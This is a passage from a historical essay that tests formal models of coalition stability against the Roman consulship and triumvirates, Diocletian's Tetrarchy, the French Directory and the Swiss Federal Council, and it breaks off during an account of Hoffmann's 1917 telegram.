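The office of proconsul had begun as a convenience. In 327 BC the consul Quintus Publilius Philo was besieging Naples when his year in office ran out, and the Romans extended his command so that he could finish. During the war with Hannibal the Senate granted about eight such extensions a year. Most extensions were short. Scipio Aemilianus, for example, needed one extra year to destroy Carthage and later one more to destroy Numantia in Spain.

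Consuls served for one year, but Pompey held his eastern commands from 67 to 62 BC, and Caesar spent eight years in Gaul. A proconsul had no equal colleague in his province, and the tribunes' authority ended at the city boundary. Beck and colleagues argue that separating military command from annual office, and above all the special commands the assemblies voted to Pompey, helped destabilise the Republic.

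The length of the commands can't be the whole explanation, though. Scipio Africanus, who defeated Hannibal, commanded armies almost without a break from 210 to 201 BC, longer than Caesar was in Gaul, and then went home. Sulla was still in his year as consul when he marched on Rome. His soldiers expected rich plunder in the east and feared that Marius would take other troops instead. Later veterans depended on their generals to get them land. It seems more likely that soldiers came to rely on individual commanders for their future, and that long commands strengthened the tie. The consuls' checks on each other offered no protection against this, because a consul's power to obstruct his colleague's bills did not let him stop a governor's legions.

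The rule that there must be exactly two consuls helped weaken power-sharing. The Romans elected more praetors, the next rank down, as their territory grew, but they never added a third consul. Devereaux notes that they did not give major wars to praetors, so when they had three such wars at once, they needed a proconsul. Keeping only two consuls therefore increased the number of commands held without a colleague.

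### Why one consul did not remove the other

In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) agree with Acemoglu and colleagues that pairs are unstable, even though in their model the stronger side can lose. The winner of a fight takes everything, and an attacker of strength *a* beats a defender of strength *d* with probability *a*^α / (*a*^α + *d*^α), where α measures how reliably strength decides the fight.

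Suppose two rulers have strengths 3 and 2 and divide the spoils 60 to 40 in peacetime. If they fight, each ruler's chance of winning is proportional to his strength raised to the power α. If α is 2, the stronger ruler wins 9 fights out of 13, or 69 per cent. That is better for him than a safe 60 per cent, so he attacks. If α is ½, luck matters more and the weaker ruler attacks, because he has a 45 per cent chance of winning everything and gets only 40 per cent in peace. One of them gains from fighting unless α is exactly 1 or they are equally strong.

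The consuls were equal in law but rarely in fame, allies or the loyalty of their soldiers, so equality probably did not keep the peace between them. Rome differed from the model in another way. The model assumes that no institution limits the winner, who removes the loser permanently and keeps the loser's share. A consul who killed his colleague would have faced the election of a new one almost at once, and his own term would have ended within the year.

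If the voters in the same example replace the loser with another man of strength 2, the victor is back at 60 per cent. A 69 per cent chance of getting 60 per cent gives him only about 42 per cent on average, so he does better to leave his colleague alone. The weaker consul also does better not to fight, whatever the value of α, because neither man can end up with a larger share than he already has.

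This protection lasts only as long as someone other than the victor fills the empty seat. After Cinna's side killed Octavius in 87 BC, Rome still had two consuls for the following year, but Cinna and Marius had appointed themselves. Caesar went further in 45 BC and served as sole consul for most of the year.

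## The Roman triumvirates and the Tetrarchy

The pact that allowed Caesar to ignore his colleague Bibulus in 59 BC was itself a way of sharing power. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus held no joint office and had only agreed privately to help one another. The name "First Triumvirate" dates from the seventeenth century. In 43 BC Octavian, Antony and Lepidus took power together openly, under a law, and in AD 293 the emperor Diocletian divided command of the Roman world among four emperors. In all three arrangements, the partners came to command their own armies and one man ended up in control. The arrangements are therefore a good test of the claim that three partners are stable until they lose one, after which the other two fight.

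### Caesar, Pompey and Crassus

In 60 BC Pompey, Rome's most famous general, needed land for his veterans and the Senate's approval for the settlement he had made in the east. Crassus, one of the richest men in the city, spoke for companies that had bid too much for the right to collect taxes in Asia and now wanted a reduction. Caesar, the least powerful of the three, wanted the consulship and then a profitable command. The senator Cato and his allies obstructed all these plans.

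Pompey and Crassus were rivals, and Crassus had helped to defeat Pompey's land bill that same year. In his *Life of Crassus*, the Greek biographer Plutarch says Caesar persuaded them that their quarrel only strengthened men like Cicero and Cato. Plutarch thought that Caesar gained the most from the pact and made himself "greatest of all through them".

As consul, Caesar got both partners what they wanted, and Pompey married Caesar's daughter Julia. Caesar then left for Gaul with an army, while the other two stayed in Rome without one. By 56 BC the pact was breaking down. Pompey suspected Crassus of backing Clodius, a gang leader who was publicly attacking Pompey. The three men's candidates kept losing elections, and Domitius Ahenobarbus planned to stand for consul and had said he would end Caesar's command.

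Caesar, Pompey and Crassus renewed their pact at Luca, on the southern edge of Caesar's province. According to Plutarch, they agreed that Caesar would keep his command, while Pompey and Crassus would become consuls and then take provinces and armies of their own. Caesar would also send soldiers home to support them at the election. Their allies delayed the vote until the soldiers arrived on winter leave, then drove the other candidates away by force. New laws gave Pompey Spain and Crassus Syria for five years, and Caesar five more years in Gaul.

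Even then they did not control the state. The voters elected Domitius consul for 54 BC, along with a man who soon deserted the three. The historian Erich Gruen regards the pact as the kind of political friendship that Roman politicians had long made. The pact was probably never a collegial executive, since the three could govern only through offices that other people often won.

The military balance among Caesar, Pompey and Crassus was also brief. Crassus left for Syria in November 55 BC and died fighting the Parthians at Carrhae in June 53, so all three commanded armies at the same time for only about a year and a half.

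### Why a third man might keep the peace

Ancient writers believed that Crassus had kept Pompey and Caesar from fighting each other. In *Pompey* (1917 translation), Plutarch wrote that the two men treated each other fairly because they feared a third champion "who waited to compete with the victor". In *The Civil War (Pharsalia)*, the Roman poet Lucan compared Crassus to an isthmus separating two seas.

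Plutarch's argument depends on the fight weakening the winner. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, the winners lose no strength by removing someone, and the weaker plotter holds back because his partner would remove him next. To illustrate Plutarch's argument, suppose Caesar has a strength of 5, Pompey 4 and Crassus 3, and the winner of a fight loses half his strength. Caesar could beat Pompey, but Crassus could then beat him because he would have only 2.5 left. If Crassus were already dead, 2.5 would be enough for Caesar to rule alone. Both arguments imply that Crassus's death made war between Caesar and Pompey more likely, so the war is not evidence for one over the other.

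War between Caesar and Pompey began about three and a half years after Crassus died in 53 BC, a long delay if his death was the cause. In 52 Pompey supported a law that let Caesar stand for consul without returning to Rome, and in 51 he opposed an attempt to recall Caesar from Gaul immediately. The death of Julia, Caesar's daughter and Pompey's wife, in 54 had not caused an immediate break either, although Lucan thought that she alone might have restrained both men. Pompey declined Caesar's offer of a great-niece as his next wife, but the two continued to help each other.

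By 50 BC, Caesar had become rich and famous in Gaul and had a large, experienced army, and Pompey had made his peace with Cato's group. The immediate dispute was about when Caesar should give up his command. The tribune Curio proposed that Caesar and Pompey both disarm, and the Senate approved this by a large majority, but neither would go first. The Senate had also taken two legions from Caesar for a war against Parthia that never happened, and the legions stayed in Italy, where Pompey could use them. Each man had good reason to doubt the other's promises, which makes this a clear case of the commitment problem.

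Many historians explain the civil war between Caesar and Pompey mainly by distrust and overconfidence, because each side expected the other to back down. Lucan, who wrote that "power endures no partner", also blamed causes that had little to do with how many men shared power, such as debt, bribery and a growing habit of passing laws by force. Crassus might have calmed the quarrel had he lived, but the end date of Caesar's command would still have been a problem. Caesar invaded Italy in January 49 BC and had defeated Pompey's side everywhere by 45. A group of senators murdered him in March 44.

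### Octavian, Antony and Lepidus

Caesar's adopted heir, Octavian, was then 18. He first fought for the Senate against Antony, who had been Caesar's fellow consul. When both consuls of 43 BC died in that campaign, Octavian marched on Rome, had himself elected consul and came to terms with Antony. Lepidus, who governed provinces in Gaul and Spain and had an army there, mediated between them.

Antony, Octavian and Lepidus met on a small river island near Mutina. Appian, in *Civil Wars*, reports that Antony and Octavian each brought five legions to the banks and 300 men to the bridges. Lepidus searched the island before he waved the others across. They talked for two days in plain sight of their soldiers and agreed to create a five-year office for themselves. Appian suggests they avoided the title of dictator because Antony had recently abolished the dictatorship.

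A tribune named Titius proposed the *lex Titia* on 27 November 43 BC. Armed men surrounded the assembly, which passed the law without time to consider it. Pelling, Bowman and colleagues (2008), in *The triumviral period*, date the start of absolute rule at Rome to this law. It made the three men "triumvirs for restoring the state" and let them make or annul laws, appoint magistrates and governors, and put citizens to death without appeal.

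The triumvirs used the last of these powers immediately. Appian says they condemned about 300 senators and 2,000 knights, the wealthy class below the senators, and that each gave up relatives and friends to have his own enemies killed. The historian François Hinard puts the total on the death lists at only about 300. The killings removed many people who might have acted as outside arbiters. Others fled to the east, where Brutus and Cassius, the leaders of Caesar's assassins, held power, or to Sicily, where Sextus Pompey, the son of Caesar's rival, had a fleet.

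When the triumvirs divided the western provinces, Antony took most of Gaul, Lepidus kept Spain and southern Gaul, and Octavian received the weakest share, Africa, Sardinia and Sicily. For the war against Brutus and Cassius, Lepidus handed over seven of his ten legions, so that Antony and Octavian could each lead 20 while he guarded Rome with three.

In the model, the three men have 43 legions in total, so any two of them have a majority. Lepidus should refuse to join either colleague against the other, because the survivor would have 20 legions to his three. If Antony and Octavian are even slightly unequal, they should want to keep Lepidus, because the weaker of them would be in danger without him. If they are exactly equal, they can safely remove him. Nobody could compare two Roman armies that precisely, so the model does not firmly predict whether Lepidus was safe.

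After Antony and Octavian defeated Brutus and Cassius at Philippi in 42 BC, they kept Lepidus as a triumvir but took Spain and southern Gaul from him, leaving him Africa.

Lepidus, the third triumvir, did not keep Antony and Octavian at peace, and for a while their armies restrained them more effectively than he did. Antony's wife and brother fought Octavian in Italy in 41 BC, and Antony besieged Octavian's garrison at Brundisium the next year. The soldiers on both sides, many of whom had served under Caesar, pressed their commanders to come to terms. Antony then took the east and Octavian the west, and Antony married Octavian's sister.

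The triumvirs' term ran out at the end of 38 BC, but none of them resigned. In the summer of 37 Antony and Octavian met at Tarentum and renewed their powers for another five years. Antony also gave Octavian 120 ships in return for a promise of 20,000 soldiers, but Octavian later sent only 2,000.

Scholars still argue about whether the triumvirs could lawfully stay in office after their term had ended. *The Triumvirate rei publicae constituendae, ἀντάρχοντες in an Inscription from Aphrodisias* questions the view that they could. It draws on the idea that contemporaries saw the office as a temporary legal form for personal power that the triumvirs would have kept anyway. If so, the end of a term did little to limit them, unlike the end of a consul's year in earlier centuries.

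### From three to one

In 36 BC Octavian and Lepidus invaded Sicily and defeated Sextus Pompey. Lepidus accepted the surrender of several of Sextus's legions and asked Octavian to give him back Spain and southern Gaul. Octavian walked into Lepidus's camp with only a few companions and won over the soldiers. He took Lepidus's army and provinces and sent him into a retirement that lasted more than twenty years. Antony was away fighting the Parthians.

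Octavian removed Lepidus deliberately and without Antony's help, which is awkward for the claim that three partners are stable. This could be explained if Octavian had by then become stronger than the other two together, but under the model he should then have removed Antony too, and he waited more than four years before he tried. Legions were probably a poor measure of power, because the soldiers could choose whom to follow. Lepidus had more legions than ever before on the day he lost them all.

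Antony lost about a third of his army in his campaign against the Parthians. Historians usually treat this defeat and his alliance with Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt, as major causes of what followed. In 34 BC he crowned their children as rulers of eastern lands, and Octavian used this to portray him as a traitor to Rome. The triumvirs' second term ended in the last days of 33 BC. Early the next year, one of the new consuls publicly denounced Octavian, who then drove both consuls out of the city by force.

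Octavian then had the state declare war on Cleopatra and defeated her and Antony at sea near Actium in September 31 BC. They killed themselves in Egypt the following summer. Octavian, who soon took the name Augustus, ruled alone until his death in AD 14. The Romans still elected two consuls every year, but neither could block him.

### Diocletian's four emperors

In the fifty years before Diocletian came to power in AD 284, Rome had about twenty emperors, and soldiers murdered most of them. The empire had to fight on several distant frontiers at once. A general who won a war there could turn his army against the emperor, so Diocletian needed commanders he could trust.

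In 286 Diocletian made his fellow officer Maximian a second senior emperor, or *Augustus*, in charge of the west. In 293 they added two junior emperors, called *Caesars*. According to the history website Key to Umbria, they carefully synchronised the ceremonies, with Diocletian investing Galerius in the Balkans and Maximian investing Constantius, probably in Milan. Historians call this the Tetrarchy, from the Greek for "rule by four". Each Caesar was to succeed his Augustus eventually, which gave the two most dangerous generals a reason to wait for power rather than seize it.

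The four ruled together for twelve years, but Diocletian dominated them. He had chosen Maximian, and the Caesars ranked below both Augusti. On 1 May 305, Diocletian abdicated in Nicomedia, in what is now Turkey, and Maximian abdicated in Milan. Key to Umbria says that Diocletian insisted on his colleague's resignation, which would mean that the two Augusti were not equals in practice. Maximian probably had not wanted to go, since he returned to politics within two years.

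The Christian writer Lactantius gives a different account in *On the manner in which the persecutors died*, in which Galerius frightened Maximian with the prospect of civil war and then forced Diocletian to step down as well. Lactantius hated Galerius for persecuting Christians and probably did not know what the emperors said in private. If his account is right, though, Diocletian had already lost control to his deputy. In either case, one emperor seems to have decided when the others would resign.

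The Tetrarchy was still arguably collegial in part. Maximian governed the west with his own army for nearly twenty years, and removing him by force would have meant civil war. But there is little evidence that he used this strength to block Diocletian's decisions. Until 305, the Tetrarchy seems more like rule by Diocletian through powerful deputies than rule by a council.

The model does allow for a stable group of this kind. If the four men have strengths of 2, 4, 8 and 13, the strongest has just under half the total strength and can find no partners for a plot. The other three could remove him, but the man with 8 would then be stronger than the remaining two combined. So all four stay until the strongest retires, when the man with 8 can remove the other two.

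With the right invented numbers, the model can reproduce both the twelve calm years and the trouble after Diocletian left. But there are simpler explanations. The junior emperors owed their positions to the senior ones and expected to succeed them, and Galerius was also Diocletian's son-in-law.

### The succession breaks down

After the abdication, Constantius and Galerius became Augusti, and two new Caesars replaced them. Many people had expected Constantius's son Constantine and Maximian's son Maxentius to be chosen. Lactantius's *De mortibus persecutorum* describes how Galerius pushed Constantine aside in front of the crowd and drew forward the little-known Maximinus Daia. The other new Caesar, Severus, was an old friend of Galerius. Constantius was formally the senior Augustus, but both new Caesars were Galerius's men.

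Less than fifteen months later, on 25 July 306, Constantius died at York. The army at once proclaimed Constantine an Augustus, but he accepted the lower rank of Caesar from Galerius (Barnes 2012, *Lactantius and Constantine*). According to Lactantius, Galerius considered burning Constantine's official portrait along with the man who brought it, but his advisers warned him that the soldiers would side with Constantine. Galerius still had the legal right to choose his colleagues, but he could do little once an army had chosen one.

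Maxentius followed Constantine's example and seized power in Rome that October, and he brought his father, Maximian, out of retirement. Galerius sent Severus, now the western Augustus, to stop them, but Severus's soldiers, who had once served under Maximian, deserted. Severus surrendered and died in captivity in 307. Galerius then invaded Italy himself and failed. Constantine married Maximian's daughter and accepted the title of Augustus from him. Key to Umbria reports that Galerius appears for a time to have recognised only himself and Maximinus as legitimate emperors.

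Galerius asked Diocletian for help, and they met Maximian at Carnuntum, on the Danube, in November 308. They made Maximian retire again, ordered Constantine to return to the rank of Caesar, and appointed Licinius, a friend of Galerius who had never been a Caesar, as western Augustus. Constantine ignored the decision, Maxentius kept Rome, and Maximinus was angry that Licinius had been promoted over him. Diocletian came as close as anyone to being an outside arbiter, but he no longer had an army and refused to take power again.

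The consulship had survived many deaths in office because voters chose the replacement. Under the Tetrarchy, the surviving emperors were supposed to choose, but an army could put forward its own candidate before they agreed. This was more likely when an emperor left a son, since soldiers who had been loyal to the father often preferred his son to a stranger.

Galerius died in 311. Constantine defeated Maxentius in 312, and Licinius defeated Maximinus the next year. Constantine and Licinius fought an indecisive war in 316 and made peace. They fought again in 324, when Constantine became sole emperor.

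### How well the trios and pairs fit

In these events, three groups of three commanders each shrank to two. So did a fourth group, Constantine's three sons, who divided the empire after his death in 337.

| Three partners | Time as a trio | How the third man fell | What happened to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar, Pompey, Crassus | about 6½ years | the Parthians killed Crassus | war after about 3½ years |
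| Octavian, Antony, Lepidus | almost 7 years | Octavian removed Lepidus | war after about 4½ years |
| Constantine, Licinius, Maximinus | about 6 months | Maximinus attacked Licinius and lost | war after about 3½ years |
| Constantine II, Constantius II, Constans | about 2½ years | Constantine II attacked Constans and died | no war; a usurper killed Constans after 10 years |

The table supports the idea that pairs are unstable fairly well. Three of the four pairs fought, and in each of those one man ended up ruling alone. The wars came much later than the model implies, but armies need time to prepare, and the rivals were often busy with other enemies.

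The evidence that trios are stable is much weaker. Only the first trio lost its third member to an outside enemy. A colleague removed Lepidus, and Maximinus and Constantine II both died after attacking a colleague. Maximinus and Constantine II may have misjudged their chances, or power in these groups may have been too unequal for the trio to be safe. But nobody has an independent measure of how strong the men were, so it is easy to choose estimates of their strength that fit what happened.

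Applying the model to these events is therefore an interpretation, and only the First Triumvirate fits it closely. Even then, all three men had armies for less than a quarter of the time, and their pact had nearly collapsed before all three had them.

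## The French Directory, 1795 to 1799

In 1795 the French created the Directory, a committee of five that shared executive power. Its members could not command troops, whereas the men who shared the Roman world each commanded an army and so could fight one another. The Directory governed for four years, longer than any other regime of the French Revolution. No director ever gained control of the other four, but in November 1799 two of them helped a general overthrow the system.

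### Five directors and two councils

After the fall of the monarchy in 1792, a single assembly, the Convention, governed France through committees. Robespierre and his colleagues on the Committee of Public Safety led the Terror, in which the authorities executed about 16,600 people in less than a year. The politicians who overthrew Robespierre in July 1794 feared both a dictator and an assembly with no checks on its power.

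They responded with the Constitution of Year III, which the Convention adopted in August 1795, in the third year of the revolutionary calendar. Boissy d'Anglas, one of its main drafters, argued that a single chief would be dangerous. He thought five directors could still act quickly but would be too divided for any of them to consider becoming a tyrant. Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Constitution of the Year III (1795)* adds that the framers split the legislature into two houses to keep it from passing laws so quickly.

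*The Constitutions and Other Select Documents Illustrative of the History of France* (Anderson, 1904) gives the full text of the constitution in English. A Council of Five Hundred proposed laws, and a Council of Ancients, with 250 members, accepted or rejected them. Elections renewed a third of each council every year. To fill a seat on the Directory, the Five Hundred drew up a list of ten candidates by secret ballot, and the Ancients chose one. One director left each year and could not return for five years. For the first four years, the directors drew lots to decide who would leave. They took turns as president for three months each. At least three directors had to be present for any decision, and each could record his opinion in a register.

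The directors appointed the generals and decided how to use the army, but no director could command troops while in office or for two years afterwards. Soldiers could not come within about 60 kilometres of the councils without the councils' permission. Only the councils could send a director to trial. Directors therefore had no lawful way to remove one another, and this outside control over removals should have made them safer from their colleagues.

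But the councils were also the directors' rivals. They controlled legislation and the budget, and the directors could not veto laws, dissolve the councils or even submit a draft law. The councils could not dismiss a director over his policies. The historian Martyn Lyons concluded that a hostile majority could paralyse the directors, who "could only reply by unconstitutional methods" (quoted in Burgess, 2017, *Parliamentary Innovation and Experimentation in the Legislative Councils of the Directory*).

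Elections could end such a deadlock, but only slowly. Because one director left each year, a new majority in the councils might need three years to gain a majority among the five directors. Changing the constitution would have taken at least nine years.

### Fructidor: three directors against two

The first directors were Barras, Reubell, La Revellière-Lépeaux, Carnot and Letourneur. For about 18 months they and the councils mostly worked together. Burgess found that the councils appointed a special commission for almost every message from the directors, and most of these commissions met briefly and agreed to what the directors wanted. One reason for this cooperation was that the Convention had reserved two thirds of the seats in the new councils for its own members.

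In the elections of spring 1797, royalists won in 62 of France's 98 departments, and only seven clearly favoured the government. The Five Hundred chose as their president Pichegru, a royalist general whom many suspected of treason. Letourneur lost his place on the Directory by lot, and the councils replaced him with Barthélemy, who may have had royalist sympathies.

The directors then split. Carnot and Barthélemy wanted to appease the councils by replacing some unpopular ministers, but Reubell and La Revellière-Lépeaux refused. According to Carnot's memoirs, Barras promised to support the change if Carnot proposed it. When Carnot did so on 14 July, Barras voted with Reubell and La Revellière-Lépeaux, and the three dismissed the ministers closest to the royalists instead. Carnot's account of the promise may not be accurate, since he had good reason to discredit Barras, who soon helped drive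 him out of France.

Barras, Reubell and La Revellière-Lépeaux could have waited for the next elections, but they risked losing their majority. In May 1798 one of the four remaining original directors would have to leave by lot, and there was a 75 per cent chance that it would be one of these three. If the councils replaced him with another opponent, the remaining two would be in the minority. The framers had intended the yearly replacement of a director as a safeguard, but it gave the majority a reason to act against its opponents first.

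In July, troops under General Hoche, who was loyal to the three, crossed the 60-kilometre limit. Deputies discussed impeaching the three directors but gave up when Carnot would not support them. General Bonaparte, who commanded the army in Italy, sent General Augereau to Paris. On 4 September 1797, or 18 Fructidor in the revolutionary calendar, Augereau's troops occupied the capital and arrested Barthélemy and more than fifty deputies. Carnot escaped. Selected members of both councils then met under military guard to approve the coup. They annulled the elections in 49 departments, which left 177 of the 750 seats empty.

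The three directors said they had stopped a royalist conspiracy. Pichegru's treason was real, and British money and agents were supporting royalist plots, but historians disagree about how dangerous the plots were. Albert Meynier and Patrice Gueniffey thought the royalists too disorganised to be a serious threat. William Doyle believes the coup did stop a royalist plan, though mainly a long-term one to win elections.

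Burgess also argues that moderate republicans still had a majority in the councils, and the available figures support this. Rapport (1998), in *Napoleon's Rise to Power*, counts 182 royalists among the deputies elected in 1797. About 125 royalists had entered in 1795, so the two groups together would have held a little over 300 of the 750 seats. They could dominate a divided legislature but not abolish the Republic by vote.

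Fructidor only superficially resembles the unstable group of five in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model. The purged councils elected two new directors, so the three who remained did not keep the empty seats for themselves. The three also had no regiments of their own and depended on generals who could later help somebody else.

### Floréal and Prairial: the councils strike back

The following spring many voters turned to the Jacobins, the radical republicans whom moderates associated with the Terror. Under the constitution, only the legislature could judge whether elections were valid. On 11 May 1798 (22 Floréal) the directors' supporters in the councils used this power to exclude 106 left-wing deputies. They carried out this coup by passing a law and didn't need troops. The government had now overturned two elections in a row, first because the right had won too many seats and then because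 the left had.

In 1799 French armies were losing in Italy, and the Jacobins gained seats again. Reubell drew the lot to leave the Directory that May, and the councils replaced him with Emmanuel Sieyès, a former priest who had helped make the Revolution and now wanted a different constitution. This time the councils moved against the directors.

The councils began by dismissing Jean-Baptiste Treilhard on a technicality. A former deputy had to wait a year before he could become a director, and they had elected Treilhard a few days too early in May 1798, a mistake they then overlooked for 13 months. According to Archontology's *France*, the Five Hundred voted for his dismissal at about eleven at night on 16 June 1799, and the Ancients agreed between one and two the next morning.

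On 18 June (30 Prairial) the councils forced La Revellière-Lépeaux and another director, Merlin de Douai, to resign. General Joubert, an ally of Sieyès, had hinted that he would send in his troops if they refused. The three new directors were Gohier, Roger-Ducos and a Jacobin general, Moulin. Barras was the only one of the original five directors still in office.

### Brumaire: the general stays

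Sieyès wanted a stronger executive and did not intend to wait nine years for it. Rapport describes how Sieyès looked for a general to support a coup. His first choice, Joubert, died in battle in August, and General Moreau hesitated. Bonaparte returned from Egypt in October. He had abandoned a failing campaign there, but the public still regarded him as the Republic's only undefeated general. At 30, he was ten years too young to become a director.

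The plotters used the constitution's rules to begin the coup. The Ancients had the power to move both councils to another town, and nobody could reverse their decision. On 9 November 1799 (18 Brumaire), members sympathetic to the plotters warned of a Jacobin plot, and the Ancients ordered the councils to move to Saint-Cloud, outside Paris. They also put Bonaparte in charge of the troops protecting the councils, although the constitution gave control of the army to the directors.

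Sieyès and Roger-Ducos resigned that morning. Barras resigned after he saw soldiers in the gardens below his office. Gohier and Moulin refused, but three directors had to be present to make a lawful decision, so the resignations left France without a working executive. This rule stopped a minority from governing alone, but it also let a majority shut down the government by resigning.

The next day Bonaparte grew impatient and walked in on the Ancients with an escort of soldiers. When a deputy asked about the constitution, he replied that they had violated it themselves in Fructidor, Floréal and Prairial, and that it "no longer has the respect of anyone". The Five Hundred were more hostile. Deputies jostled him and demanded that he be outlawed. His brother Lucien, the council's president, told the guards outside that men with daggers were terrorising the majority, and grenadiers under General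 Murat cleared the hall. That evening a remnant of the Five Hundred voted to replace the Directory with three consuls: Bonaparte, Sieyès and Roger-Ducos.

Since 1797, politicians had used generals to win disputes they could not settle lawfully. Rapport thinks the generals acted partly from republican conviction, but also because the war had brought them money and rank, which a restored monarchy might have taken away. In Fructidor their interests matched those of the three directors. By Brumaire the politicians had given soldiers the final say in their disputes, and Bonaparte saw no reason to return it to Sieyès.

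### Three consuls, one decision

The three provisional consuls were equal in law, but Roger-Ducos told Bonaparte that the right to preside was his. Sieyès proposed that the new constitution give each consul independent control of his own field. Bonaparte prevailed, and in December 1799 the Constitution of Year VIII made him First Consul for ten years.

This constitution also provided for a Second and a Third Consul, Cambacérès and Lebrun. The First Consul alone promulgated laws and appointed ministers, officers and most judges. On other matters his colleagues could give advice, sign a register to record their presence and write down their opinions. After that, in Anderson's translation, "the decision of the First Consul suffices". The directors had kept a similar register, but each also had a vote. Sieyès turned down the post of Second Consul because he refused to be Bonaparte's "aide-de-camp".

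The provisional consuls shared power for about six weeks. Their arrangement then gave way to single rule, but historians usually treat those weeks as the last stage of Bonaparte's coup.

The new Senate was formally an outside arbiter that chose the consuls and could annul unconstitutional acts. But Rapport notes that Bonaparte used the Senate's power to interpret the constitution as a way to issue decrees without consulting less obedient bodies. Velley (2019), in *Une constitution trop « vivante »*, likewise describes how the Senate was used first to reinterpret the constitution and then to distort it.

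Bonaparte became consul for life in August 1802, after a popular vote. The other two consuls, Cambacérès and Lebrun, also received life tenure, but Bonaparte still made the decisions. In May 1804 he became emperor. Buffalo State's text of the *Constitution of the Year XII* begins, "The government of the French Republic is entrusted to an emperor". Cambacérès and Lebrun received grand titles at his court. French coins carried the words "French Republic" until the end of 1808.

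### Why the Directory failed

Some of the Directory's bad reputation comes from Bonaparte, who overthrew it. *Le Directoire*, a French history of the regime, points out that immediately after the Brumaire coup he began accusing the Directory of ruining and humiliating France, to justify seizing power. Historians who admired him repeated the charge for more than a century.

Georges Lefebvre and Lyons put much of the blame on the constitution, which offered no peaceful way to resolve a conflict between the directors and the councils. La Revellière-Lépeaux agreed, but he had helped lead the Fructidor coup and had an obvious interest in saying that the law had left him no choice. The missing procedure was a weakness, but the same rules had worked for 18 months. Switzerland's governing council, which also cannot veto laws or dissolve parliament, has lasted since 1848.

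Rapport gives more weight to the war, which drained the treasury, made people hate conscription and left the government dependent on its generals. Yet France was winning in September 1797, and by the end of October 1799 its armies had also contained the latest threats. The war better explains why popular generals were available than why politicians turned to them.

The third explanation is that the rulers refused to accept election results. Howard Brown argues that after Fructidor the directors abandoned constitutional government for repression and began to build a modern "security state". Burgess thinks they could instead have tried to unite the moderates in the councils against the royalists. Nobody can know whether this would have worked. The moderates had no organised party, and many of the deputies they would have had to tolerate wanted to end the Republic. But each annulled election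 made it harder to ask anyone else to respect the constitution, as Bonaparte's answer to the Ancients showed.

*Le Directoire* looks further back, to the 1795 decision to build a republic without democracy. Only about 30,000 electors, who had to meet a property requirement, chose the deputies. This may help explain why so few people defended the councils in 1799, though Rapport also mentions general exhaustion after ten years of revolution.

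The directors' refusal to accept electoral defeat seems the best explanation for the first two coups, and the constitution made that refusal more tempting. The number of directors is harder to blame, because they could settle their disagreements by three votes to two, and the conflict that destroyed them was with the councils and the voters.

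## The Swiss Federal Council since 1848

In 1798 French troops occupied Switzerland and set up a republic led by a five-member directory copied from the French one. One of the directors, Frédéric-César de La Harpe, was planning a coup when the legislature abolished the directory in January 1800, and three more coups followed by April 1802. The Federal Council, which has governed since 1848, shares several features with that directory, but no councillor has taken over the others' power and no general has overthrown them.

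### How seven equal members govern

In 1847 the liberal, mostly Protestant cantons defeated a league of Catholic ones in a civil war that lasted less than four weeks. The next year the victors wrote a federal constitution that gave executive power to a council of seven. The arrangement was familiar to the Swiss because councils had long run the cantons.

The 246 members of the Federal Assembly, both houses of parliament sitting together, elect the council every four years, soon after the general election. They vote by secret ballot on one seat at a time, and the winner needs more than half of the valid votes. Any citizen with the right to vote is eligible, according to admin.ch's *Federal Council election*, and parliament must ensure that the country's regions and languages are fairly represented.

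Between these elections, parliament cannot remove the council by a vote of no confidence. *Executive-Legislative Relations* (Lijphart, 2012) classifies 36 democracies and finds only one, Switzerland, where parliament chooses the executive but cannot dismiss it in this way. *Political executives* (Andeweg, 2024) also treats the Swiss system as a case of its own. Like France's directors, the council can neither veto laws nor dissolve parliament, but the Swiss parliament can replace all seven councillors at a single election, whereas the directors were replaced one a year. Councillors normally stay in office when parliament or the voters reject one of their proposals.

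The Assembly elects one of the seven councillors as president for a year. The president chairs the meetings, has the casting vote in a tie and can act for the council in an emergency, but cannot give the others orders or serve two years in a row. In the nineteenth century the Assembly still chose its favourites repeatedly. According to Swissinfo, Karl Schenk and Emil Welti each held the office six times. Since the 1890s the presidency has rotated by seniority, regardless of popularity.

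Each of the seven members heads one department, such as finance or defence, but the council makes the important decisions together. The department in charge drafts a proposal, the other six members comment in writing, and the council then discusses it. The council decides most matters by consensus and the rest by majority vote. All seven are then expected to defend the result in public, even those who opposed it.

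The councillors cannot remove one another, so the council's survival with seven members is not evidence for Acemoglu and colleagues' model. They do decide together who runs which department, which gives them a punishment short of removal that the model lacks. In 2010 the majority gave the justice department to the newly elected Simonetta Sommaruga, reportedly against her wishes.

### The party formula

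For the first 43 years, all seven councillors came from the liberal camp that had won the civil war. Their Catholic opponents used the referendum against them after the Swiss introduced it for ordinary laws in 1874. Citizens who collect enough signatures, today 50,000, can force a popular vote on a new law. In 1891 voters rejected the purchase of a railway company, and Councillor Welti resigned over the defeat. The liberals then helped elect a Catholic Conservative, Josef Zemp, in his place.

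A farmers' party, the forerunner of today's People's Party, won a seat in 1929, and the Social Democrats won one in 1943. In 1959 four councillors stepped down together, and parliament used the vacancies to give two seats to each of the three largest parties and one to the fourth. This arrangement, which became known as the "magic formula", is a custom that no law requires, and parliament has since changed it. The table uses the parties' present names.

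| Years | Liberals | Centre | Social Democrats | People's Party | Conservative Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1848–1891 | 7 | – | – | – | – |
| 1960–2003 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 2004–2007 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2009–2015 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| since 2016 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |

Councillors serve for ten years on average, according to admin.ch's *Federal Council elections since 1848*, and only four have ever stood for re-election and lost. Ulrich Ochsenbein lost in 1854 after falling out with both main political camps in his home canton of Bern. Jean-Jacques Challet-Venel opposed a plan to centralise the state and lost his seat in 1872. Ruth Metzler lost hers in 2003 because the People's Party had grown and parliament gave it her party's second seat. The fourth was Christoph Blocher, who had replaced her. The council has had about fifty general elections, usually with six or seven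 members standing again, so there have been four defeats in roughly 300 attempts.

### Hoffmann's private diplomacy

Until 1914 the president of the year usually ran foreign affairs, so the department changed hands every January. Arthur Hoffmann, president in 1914, kept the department after his year ended. In the spring of 1917 a Swiss socialist, Robert Grimm, travelled to Petrograd to explore a peace between Russia and Germany, and asked Hoffmann what terms Germany wanted. Hoffmann replied by coded telegram without consulting the full council. A separate peace would have freed German troops to fight France and Britain, so his reply was a serious breach of neutrality.

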